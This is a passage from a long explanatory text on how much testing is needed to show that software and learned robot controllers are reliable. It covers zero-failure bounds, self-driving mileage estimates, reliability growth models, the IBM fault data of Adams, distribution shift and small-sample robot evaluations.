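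Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in the same year, calculated how long it would take to test software to such a level. The two NASA researchers took a system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about 10^10 hours on average. They then calculated how long a test would last until the first failure, with different numbers of copies running at once:

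| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a firm conclusion, because a single failure gives little information about the failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the required level, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 3.4 million years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

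They also describe a way to avoid the problem. Software can fail each time it handles an input, so the test must cover a certain number of inputs, and its length depends on how quickly a computer can process them. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the target, it must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10^15 of them. Software that receives inputs only occasionally has far fewer chances to fail during a flight, so its test can cover fewer inputs. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1,900 years for software that receives one input a minute, 32 years for one an hour, 16 months for one a day and 16 days for one a month.

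Butler and Finelli do not expect this to help many control systems. Flight controllers read their sensors at least ten times a second, and the restaurant robot's control loop runs at a similar rate. Software that receives inputs less often usually does more work on each one, so each test takes longer. A person or a program also has to check every answer.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a developer would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years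 to cover that distance.

For comparison, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The zero-failure bound on their death rate is 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the rate for human drivers. Robotaxi companies have since driven many times as far.

A test without a single death is the best case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some failures occurred along the way:

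| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with none in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's own rate, to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
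| A rate 20% lower than this human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The times are for the same 100 cars. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock estimate that a car with 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers must be driven 5 billion miles to show the improvement with 95 per cent confidence, if the number of deaths turns out as expected. By chance the number will be higher about half the time, and the test will then miss the improvement. Driving 11 billion miles raises the chance of detecting it to 80 per cent. For a car that is only 5 per cent better, the same chance requires 215 billion miles.

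So a hundred cars could show within months that they injure no more people than human drivers do, but only if nobody is hurt in the test. Showing the same for deaths would take them more than a decade. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, warns in a mailing list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that companies have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, such as comparing their own driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

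### What a strong prior belief changes

These calculations leave out what the developer knew before the test. A developer with good reason to trust the software might need fewer clean runs, and a Bayesian calculation can estimate how many fewer.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who needs software with an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000. They look for prior beliefs that would justify this level of confidence if the test produced no failures. Under one such prior, the engineer must believe before testing that the software has a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, so the 1,000 failure-free hours raise that figure by only about four percentage points.

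An engineer can rarely justify a complete prior, but might be able to justify one statement about it, such as 90 per cent confidence that a car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues consider every prior that fits the statement and use the most pessimistic one, a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

For a test without deaths, the most pessimistic prior assigns 90 per cent probability to a death rate one hundredth of the human rate and 10 per cent to a rate just above the human one. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are therefore nine to one before the test. Since 95 per cent confidence requires odds of nineteen to one, the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. According to Zhao and colleagues, this takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the initial confidence is only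 10 per cent, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in test miles comes almost entirely from the starting belief. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the test itself is weak evidence. A death during the test also adds more miles under this method. After one death, an engineer who started with 90 per cent confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an engineer who started from equal weights.

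The starting belief therefore needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation results, or a separate safety system that can stop the car without relying on any learned component. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. But the researchers say that finding evidence strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem.

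A company's past successes are weaker evidence than they may appear. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n products of a development method have been satisfactory, and one knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will be satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 per cent after eight successes. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

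### Assumptions behind the numbers

The zero-failure bound holds only if the runs are independent, the software stays the same, the tests come from the operational profile, and the test oracle is right.

Independence means that the outcome of one run does not affect the chances of the next. Suppose that once the restaurant robot has lost track of its position, it fails about ten deliveries in a row before somebody restarts it. Failures then come in bursts with long clean stretches between them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model of dependent runs. In that model, a robot like this with an overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 clean deliveries, compared with 5 per cent if failures were independent. After 3,000 clean deliveries, the upper bound on its failure rate would therefore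 be about 1 per cent, ten times higher than the simple formula gives.

Repeating the same test has a similar effect. If the 3,000 deliveries were 30 situations repeated 100 times, and the robot did the same thing each time, the developer has only 30 independent results and a bound of 9.5 per cent.

Salako and Zhao found that a long run of passed tests can reduce confidence in the software. In one example, an assessor starts out 75 per cent confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 runs, but has some doubt that the runs are independent. As clean runs accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 rises, then falls. Even software that fails only once in 100,000 runs should fail in several million. If it never does, the tests may be too easy or the oracle may be missing failures.

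This effect does not occur if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, because that would also explain the clean record. The assessor's confidence then levels off below certainty. A few isolated failures can also help, since they show that the tests can produce a failure and the oracle can notice it.

After a software change, the old test record could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the developer cannot tell which, because a fix may remove a fault or introduce a worse one. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the clean runs since the last fix. If a developer makes 500 test deliveries a week for six weeks and updates the software every Monday, only the last 500 count, and the bound is 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*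 (2021) also requires that the tests use the same version of the software. Koopman notes that this is hard for self-driving cars, because every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate the miles driven before it.

If the tests are easier than real use, the bound is too low. The robot with the faulty emergency stop has a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 deliveries without a failure in the quiet café, which would give a bound of 0.03 per cent. Its failure rate in the crowded restaurant is more than 30 times that bound. If the developer tests in the restaurant and sells to the café, the bound will be too high, which is the safer mistake. Engineers can aim for a high bound by testing in crowded rooms more often than the robot will work in them, but this helps only if the software fails more often in those rooms. Even a correct operational profile can go out of date as customers, buildings and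 habits change.

An oracle that misses failures makes the bound too low. If it misses half of them at random, the real bound after 3,000 apparently clean deliveries is 0.2 per cent. If nobody checks whether the soup has spilled, the record gives no upper bound on the spill rate. An oracle that raises false alarms makes the bound too high, because it counts good runs as failures.

A run of passed tests can be especially hard to judge when a safety monitor is able to intervene. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or stops it. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, that does not show that it needed to brake. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, using a traffic model that may be wrong. The paper also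 shows that if testers record only how many times the monitor failed, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Repeated situations, easy tests and missed failures all make the software look better than it is. These violations can easily occur together when a developer tests in one convenient building.

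### Modest targets

None of this makes testing useless as evidence of reliability. If the target is modest, a developer can often reach it.

Littlewood calculates that if software acts only on demand, as in a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, it must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to show with 99 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after the regulator had licensed it. The tests before licensing were intensive but did not represent real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Experts judged that all the evidence available at that stage supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. Engineers then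 re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

Faster computers have made stricter reliability targets reachable for some software. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, notes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that about 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the software fails at most once in a million tests. His team ran 320 tests a second per processor core on a control algorithm already in use, including the time to check every answer against a formal specification. At that speed, one core would finish the 4.6 million tests in about four hours.

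Ashmore also argues that even a rough figure is useful. Engineers who assess a whole system combine the failure rates of its parts, and if they assume that the software practically never fails, they may work on improving the wrong part. He accepts that the method works poorly for real-time software, where the claim is about failures per hour and the same calculation requires 4.6 million hours of testing.

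Testing can still be a feasible way to support a claim of a higher failure rate per hour. According to Littlewood, it takes about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure to show with 99 per cent confidence that a system averages 10,000 hours between failures. A hundred restaurant robots working around the clock would complete those hours in 19 days. In service, if the robots worked ten hours a day, there might be one failure among them every ten days. That rate would probably be acceptable if the failures led to cold meals, but not if they burned children.

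The target also depends on what the machine replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, which was only a proposal when they wrote. Surgery by humans is known to go wrong fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though readers have often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do, and cheaper computers have moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. Once a developer can run a billion tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulated environment and the test oracle are good enough for a billion passed tests to mean anything.

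## Does testing and fixing until nothing fails leave software without faults?

The zero-failure bound applies to software that stays the same throughout the test. Usually, though, developers test until something fails, repair the fault that caused it and continue testing, perhaps hundreds of times. The failure rate tends to fall as they do this, which engineers call reliability growth. Even if they continue until nothing fails, they can't conclude that they have removed every fault, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, and any that remain are the hardest to find by testing.

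### Why frequent faults go first

Suppose the restaurant robot has three faults. The first makes it overlook a raised hand, in one delivery out of 10. The second makes it lose its position after somebody moves a table, in one delivery out of 1,000. The third makes it freeze when two messages arrive at the same instant, in one delivery out of 100,000. The 30 test robots make 3,000 deliveries in a ten-hour day, so on average they encounter the raised-hand fault after two minutes, the moved-table fault after about three hours and the freeze after 33 days. Fixing the raised-hand fault prevents 99 per cent of failures, while fixing the freeze prevents about one in 10,000.

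Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, describes this process by assuming that each fault causes failures at random at its own constant rate, independently of the others, and that engineers remove it permanently after its first failure. After t hours of testing, a fault with a rate of λ failures per hour remains with probability e^(−λt), so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. This contribution is tiny for faults that cause frequent failures, which testing has almost certainly caught, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever cause a failure. It is largest, at 1/(e·t) or about 0.37/t, for a fault that causes a failure about once in t hours.

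So if a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours of testing and fixing is at most 0.37N/t, whatever the rates of the individual faults. With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the limit is an average of one failure every 270 hours. Doubling the test time halves this limit, but no amount of testing brings it to zero. To calculate it, engineers need to know the maximum number of faults the program could have started with, which they rarely do.

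### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system. After every tenth failure, they used a reliability growth model to estimate the mean time to failure, which is how long the software will run on average before it fails again. Four of their ten estimates show the trend:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure |
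|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time rose nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

The later repairs took longer to reach and reduced the failure rate less. Going from the 40th failure to the 50th took 3,709 units of test time and lowered the estimated failure rate by 0.8 failures per 1,000 units. Going from the 120th to the 130th took 17,879 units and lowered it by less than 0.2. Each unit of test time reduced the estimated rate about 23 times as much in the earlier period as in the later one. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

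### Faults that strike once in 5,000 years

In a study published in 1984, Ed Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise the results, averaged over the nine products:

| How often one such fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
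|---|---|---|
| once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| once in 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| once in 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Adams got the 5,000-year figure from a model in which each fault causes problems at random while the software runs, at its own rate, and estimated how many faults there were at each rate. Rare faults show up in such data because so many customers use the same program. If 10,000 machines run it around the clock, a fault that causes a problem once in 5,000 years of running will do so about twice a year across all of them. The model groups faults into coarse classes whose rates are about a factor of three apart, so "5,000 years" describes the rarest group and is not a measurement of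 any single fault.

If IBM had repaired only the 1.4 per cent of these faults that caused failures most often, it would have prevented 54 per cent of the failures, making the products much more reliable while leaving more than 98 per cent of the faults in place. Repairing only the 62 per cent that caused failures least often would have prevented about 3 per cent of the failures.

A fleet of 1,000 restaurant robots working ten hours a day accumulates about 417 years of running in a year. A fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running would show up in the fleet about once in 12 years, so the product could easily be retired before anyone saw it. The fault would still be serious if it made a robot drive into somebody, though not if it only made one freeze beside an empty table.

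### One program, debugged fifty times

In ordinary testing, engineers repair a fault after it first causes a failure, so they have only one observation from which to estimate how often it would have caused failures. Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing avoided this problem by putting the faults back, in an experiment they ran for NASA (*Software reliability*, 1982). Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan extended the experiment in *Software Reliability* (1984).

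In the first study, two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. Each program had to compile and pass a fixed set of tests before the experiment started. The researchers then fed it random inputs and compared its answers with those of an older program that had been in use for some time. When the answers differed, they recorded the fault and the number of inputs since the previous fault, repaired the program and carried on. Once they reached a stopping point, they restored the original faulty program and began again with new random inputs, 50 times in all.

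Ten faults appeared in program A1 over its 50 runs. The most frequent caused a failure on 82 per cent of inputs, and the two rarest on about 2 in 100,000 each. Each of those two appeared in only one run, so in the other 49, testing ended with that fault undetected and still in the program. Some popular models of the time assumed that all faults were equally likely to cause a failure, and Nagel and Skrivan concluded that their results invalidated many of the models in use.

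Nagel and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the programmer and the inputs. A programmer with more than 20 years of experience wrote a program for the same problem as A1. It initially failed on about one input in 760, whereas A1 had failed on almost every input. Its failure rate then fell with each repair at a fairly similar pace to A1's. When the researchers changed how often each kind of input arose for another program, a fault that had affected about one input in 100 did not appear in any of the 50 runs. Engineers who tested with only the second mixture of inputs would have left that fault in the program.

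Other researchers repeated this work twice more, although replications are very rare in software engineering, according to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018). *An experiment in software reliability*, a NASA experiment with radar-tracking programs, also found that some faults caused failures much more often than others, and that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as engineers fixed the faults.

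### From six failure rates to 340,000 years

Butler and Finelli used that straight line to ask how long testing and fixing would take to produce software good enough for a flight controller. They took the failure rates of program A1 at six stages. Their table numbers the stages from one repair, but in the 1984 report by Nagel and colleagues the first rate, 98 per cent, applies before any repair. That report had also corrected some of the rates:

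| Faults repaired | Failures per input, as Butler and Finelli used them | Corrected in 1984 | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.00077 | 0.00061 | 0.00026 |

The fitted line is ln p = 0.236 − 1.415k, where p is the probability that an input reveals the k-th fault. Each repair divides the failure rate by about four. The flight controller must fail on fewer than about 2.8 in 10^15 inputs. The line first drops below that at the 24th fault, so the engineers would have to repair the first 23. The 23rd would cause a failure on about 9 in 10^15 inputs. Finding it would take about 107 trillion inputs on average, or about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the first study, the same calculation gives 9 to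 58 repairs, and 45,000 to 680,000 years to find the last fault.

Under the same model, software that receives only one input a minute would need 17 repairs. Even if engineers could test it a thousand times faster than it runs in service, finding the 17th fault would take about 42 years.

The number of repairs is only illustrative, and Butler and Finelli state that the calculation assumes a perfect fit. The six failure rates span about three powers of ten, and the line extends them by another eleven. The line doesn't fit even those six rates especially well. A1 failed about one-seventh as often as the line predicts after two repairs, and about three times as often after five. A line through only the last four rates, which avoids the distortion from the early, very frequent faults, falls by about a third with each repair. It reaches the target after about 68 repairs, three times as many as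 the line through all six rates.

A model can also fit past failures well and still predict future ones badly. In *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), which reports work done with Ariela Sofer, Miller argues that relying on a single family of curves cannot be justified. They instead make weaker assumptions and calculate the highest and lowest paths the failure rate could take. If the only assumptions are that the rate never rises and that its fall never speeds up, it could do anything from staying at today's level forever to dropping in a straight line to zero. Stronger assumptions narrow this range, but they cannot come from the record of past failures.

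The length of the test depends much less on the model. A fault that causes failures slightly more often than the target allows will take hundreds of trillions of inputs to appear, whether it is the 23rd fault or the 68th. For a flight controller, that means hundreds of thousands of years or more. As with the life tests in the previous section, the test is long because the target is strict.

### Repairs that add faults

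All these calculations assume that every repair works. But an engineer can misdiagnose the cause, fix one symptom and leave another, or add a new fault. Some robotaxi developers have issued a fix and then seen the problem return. Littlewood and Strigini say that a model can easily allow for repairs that do nothing by including a probability that the failure rate stays the same. Repairs that add faults are much harder to model, because there is no limit to how much worse they can make the software.

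Cobb and Mills explain that programmers build the parts of a system to fit a common design, so a repair that makes one part behave correctly by itself can stop it fitting the others. They also report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to an earlier attempt to fix something else. This is a second-hand account by advocates of a method meant to replace debugging, so it is better evidence that bad repairs happened often than of how often they happen today.

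Repairing a fault can also expose another. Suppose the engineers correct the typing mistake that kept the camera's report at "no person". The camera software may have its own fault that makes it mistake a coat stand for a person, which had no effect while nothing used the camera's report. After the repair, the robot makes an emergency stop every time it passes the coat stand, perhaps while carrying soup. The ten thousand earlier deliveries provide no evidence about this problem because it could not occur in them. Faults can also add to each other's effects. Miller mentions NASA experiments in which a program with two faults failed more often than their separate failure rates would suggest.

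Evidence gathered before a repair can still be useful afterwards, depending on what the repair changed, although Mills and Littlewood both discard all of it. If engineers change only the stopping rule and check it on all four combinations of reports, earlier deliveries still provide some evidence that the robot can find Table 3. They provide less if the new code takes longer to run, because the robot's programs share a processor and slower code can delay the others. Retraining a learned controller may change its behaviour everywhere, so earlier results provide less evidence of how it will behave.

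If a repair adds a fault that causes frequent failures, testers can easily catch it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a repair added a fault which causes a failure in one delivery out of 100. About 400 deliveries without a failure would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, and the 30 test robots could make them in an hour and a half. If the new fault causes a failure in one delivery out of 10,000, the same reduction takes about 40,000 deliveries, or 13 days. Each repair near the end of a test programme therefore removes a rare fault and may add one that is just as hard to detect. Adams concluded that once software had run for hundreds of months, a typical user would do better to install most fixes only after the fault had caused trouble.

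### Finding faults without waiting for them

Cobb and Mills used Adams's figures to compare two ways of choosing tests. Usage testing draws tests from the operational profile, so it finds frequent faults first. Coverage testing is meant to exercise every path through the program, and Cobb and Mills assume it is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. They calculate that usage testing is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures, because most of the faults that coverage testing finds rarely cause a failure.

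That is a good argument for usage testing if the goal is to reduce the failure rate. Coverage testing is better for trying to remove every fault, because a test drawn from the operational profile will almost never find a 5,000-year fault. It is also better if a rare fault could kill someone or if somebody might trigger it on purpose. Adams's rates describe how often users trigger faults by accident, but an attacker who knows which input causes a failure can cause it at once.

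A person or AI model reading the code can also notice a wrong threshold or a missing case without running the program, so the effort needed to find a fault this way does not depend on how often it would cause a failure. Cobb and Mills favour having engineers argue step by step that each part of a program meets its specification. According to the data they cite, this leaves two to five repairs per thousand lines of code for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 after programmers have tested and debugged the parts themselves. Better search methods can therefore remove faults that would otherwise have stayed in the software for years, though in these figures some faults still remained.

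### When nothing fails any more

Sometimes failures do stop. For one of the problems in the 1984 study, two experienced programmers each wrote a version, and testing revealed a single fault in each. After the repairs, one version handled 25,000 more random inputs without a failure and the other handled 22,000. These versions may have had no faults left, but even 25,000 inputs without a failure put the zero-failure bound at only about one failure in 8,000 inputs, so a fault as rare as the two rarest in program A1 would probably have gone unnoticed.

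Cobb and Mills describe software that had been used far more, the 63,000 lines of code in IBM's Wheelwriter electronic typewriter. After more than six years and millions of users, nobody had reported a software failure. If a million of these typewriters ran for an hour a day, they would accumulate about 42,000 years of running in a year, and a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running would do so about eight times. The Wheelwriter's record is strong evidence that its software had few faults that users would notice and report, but weaker evidence about faults that occasionally dropped a letter, since most typists would blame themselves and retype it.

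## What changes when the controller is learned?

An engineer can notice a wrong distance threshold by reading the code, even if it rarely causes a failure. Nobody can check a learned controller this way. Two of the four learned controllers that *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested on a real robot arm have about three billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts. No single parameter means "stop for a person", so reading through them would not reveal a fault. Developers of learned controllers therefore depend more on testing, and the tests are also harder to interpret.

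### Failures without a faulty line

Suppose the restaurant robot gets a learned controller for its arm so that it can clear glasses from tables. A person steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred demonstrations, and training adjusts the controller until it produces similar movements from similar camera images. Afterwards the arm clears most glasses well but knocks over those near the table's edge beside a dark napkin.

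The program that runs the controller does its arithmetic correctly, so there is no line of code to repair. The demonstrations may have included too few glasses beside dark napkins, but the engineers can only guess at that until they add some and train again. They can recognise a failure because they can state the result they want, such as the glass standing upright on the tray within a minute. But they have no written specification of how the arm should move for each image, because they used training to avoid writing one.

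In a learned controller, the nearest equivalent of a fault is a range of situations in which the controller behaves wrongly, and it can lie right next to a range in which the controller behaves well. In ordinary code, a tester can look up the threshold at which behaviour changes and try a value on either side of it. A learned controller has no visible thresholds, so correct behaviour at 10 and 20 centimetres from an edge is weaker evidence of correct behaviour at 15 centimetres than it would be for ordinary code.

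Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, compared two policies for folding a T-shirt with two robot arms. They ran each policy five times from each of five fixed starting arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. The overall success rates were 72 and 80 per cent, but a tester who happened to use mainly the easy arrangements would have reported nearly 100 per cent.

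A policy can also succeed for the wrong reason. In preliminary experiments for *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) found that policies could sometimes complete a task meant to depend on an object's properties or position by using a learned movement that happened to suit the set-up. For example, if the pink block is always on the left, an arm that always reaches left will pass a test of colour recognition, but it will fail if the block is moved.

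### Distribution shift

The distribution of situations in the training data is how common each kind is, including those that are rare or absent. Distribution shift occurs when the situations in use follow a different distribution. Suppose the engineers recorded all their demonstrations in afternoon light, with straight-sided tumblers and the instruction "clear the glasses". In the evening, candles throw reflections on the table. Later the owner buys wine glasses with stems, and a new waiter says "take the empties away". A person would hardly notice these changes, but the candles alter the image the controller receives, the stems require a different grip, and the new instruction mentions neither clearing nor glasses.

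A learned controller still produces a movement when its input is unlike its training examples, and unless the developers add a separate failure detector, nothing in it reports that the input is unfamiliar. Hand-written code can also go wrong in new surroundings, but a rule such as "stop if the distance is below 2 metres" applies in the same way at every distance. Training constrains a learned controller only near the examples in its training data, and elsewhere its behaviour may or may not be sensible.

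Kress-Gazit and colleagues probably saw a shift of this kind after they reorganised their laboratory. One of their shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the starting arrangements. After the reorganisation, it failed all eight runs from the same four arrangements, two of which had never led to a failure before. The software and the task had not changed, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they had recorded the starting positions.

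The effects are also large in simulated tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a benchmark in which changing one factor of the scene cut success by a third to a half, and changing all of them together cut it by more than three quarters. In another benchmark, the best policy went from succeeding in about half its runs to a fifth of them, and was no longer the best.

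One response is to test the shifts deliberately. *CORE-RL* adds different levels of noise to the sensor readings and the motor commands, and approves a policy only for the levels at which its failure bound stays below the agreed limit. Each combination of levels needs its own series of runs. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails in at most 5 per cent of runs, so a grid of ten sensor levels and ten motor levels takes 5,900. That is easy in simulation, but at two minutes a run it would occupy a physical arm non-stop for eight days. The grid also varies only noise, so it does not test how the policy handles a new kind of object, such as a wine glass.

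### How laboratories test robot policies

Physical tests of robot policies are usually small. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen surveyed, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, but 19 of those omit the number of runs. Among the 39 that give a number of runs per condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. Arkhangelskiy found that 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none reported a margin of error. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that physical evaluations often stop at 10 to 60 runs. Some evaluations are more careful, including one that used 50 to 200 runs per condition and hid from the evaluators which policy was running.

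Developers also use fixed benchmarks, which are standard sets of mostly simulated tasks. These allow thousands of runs, but a policy can do well on them even if it can't handle anything new. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab* that the training and test scenes in LIBERO, a popular benchmark, are often nearly identical. They built 120 new simulated pick-and-place tasks and tested five policies trained only on data from real robots. The best policy succeeded in 28 per cent of runs overall and 13.5 per cent of runs on the most complex tasks.

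The standard of success varies too. Abuelsamen found one paper that counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and another that required only half a second in simulation. A third paper reported its results under two sets of thresholds, and the choice of thresholds could change the success rate of the same runs by nearly 20 points. Some tests check only the final result. Yang and colleagues show a run that counts as a success even though the robot picked up an orange it should have left alone.

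### What twenty trials can show

After 20 test runs without a failure, a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent. At that rate, a restaurant robot that clears 300 glasses a day would break or abandon about 42 of them. Lowering the upper bound to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure.

When policies fail often, researchers mostly want to know which of two is better, and that also takes many runs. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 independent runs for each policy to tell a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70. The number follows from the usual formula for comparing two proportions. With n runs each, chance variation in the measured difference has a standard deviation of

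√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n) ≈ 0.67 / √n.

For a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured difference. Setting 0.1 = 2.8 × 0.67 / √n gives an n of roughly 350 runs per policy, and the full formula gives 356. The two policies together need 712 runs, which take one arm about 24 hours at two minutes a run.

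With 20 runs of each policy, the standard deviation of the measured difference is 15 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference. The worse policy would come out ahead about one time in five and tie about one time in ten. According to Abuelsamen, 20 runs each cannot reliably distinguish even two methods that are 20 points apart.

The raw counts therefore matter as much as the percentages. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies flip and serve a pancake. One succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and the other in 11 of 17. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, there is still an 11 per cent probability that the second policy has the higher true success rate. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero.

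### A protocol for fairer comparisons

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down what counts as success before the first run. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. They suggest the person who designed the task should write the criteria and somebody else should apply them, because a newcomer will notice what the wording leaves out.

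For each run, the evaluators should put the objects in matching positions, using marks on the table or a live camera image laid over a stored one. They should alternate between the policies within a session, so a change in the light affects all of them. The person judging should not know which policy is running. The people who recorded the demonstrations should not do the evaluation, because they know how to arrange a scene so the robot succeeds.

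The researchers also want evaluators to record the steps of each task and describe the failures. In one of their comparisons, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, and nearly all its failures were bad grips. The second succeeded in 14 and picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. With glasses instead of energy bars, the first policy would leave broken glass on the floor and the second would leave glasses in odd places. A restaurant would care much more about that difference than about the one extra success.

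Testers can also learn more from each run by measuring more than success or failure. Arkhangelskiy recorded how long a robot arm took to move each object from one bin to another and compared the full distributions of times. This distinguished two fairly similar policies after 25 runs per object. He estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points in success rate alone would take 600 to 1,500 paired runs per object. Comparing times can show that two policies differ, but not which is safer. When Arkhangelskiy ranked the policies by two reasonable summaries of the same data, one policy came third by one summary and first by the other.

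### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Evaluators would like to stop comparing two policies once one is clearly ahead. But an ordinary statistical test is valid only if they fix the number of runs in advance. If they check after every run and stop the first time the difference looks significant, they will mistake a chance difference for a real one far more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time.

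Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test, which allows a check after every run. It keeps a score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with the old policy and one with the new, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ × (result of the new policy − result of the old policy).

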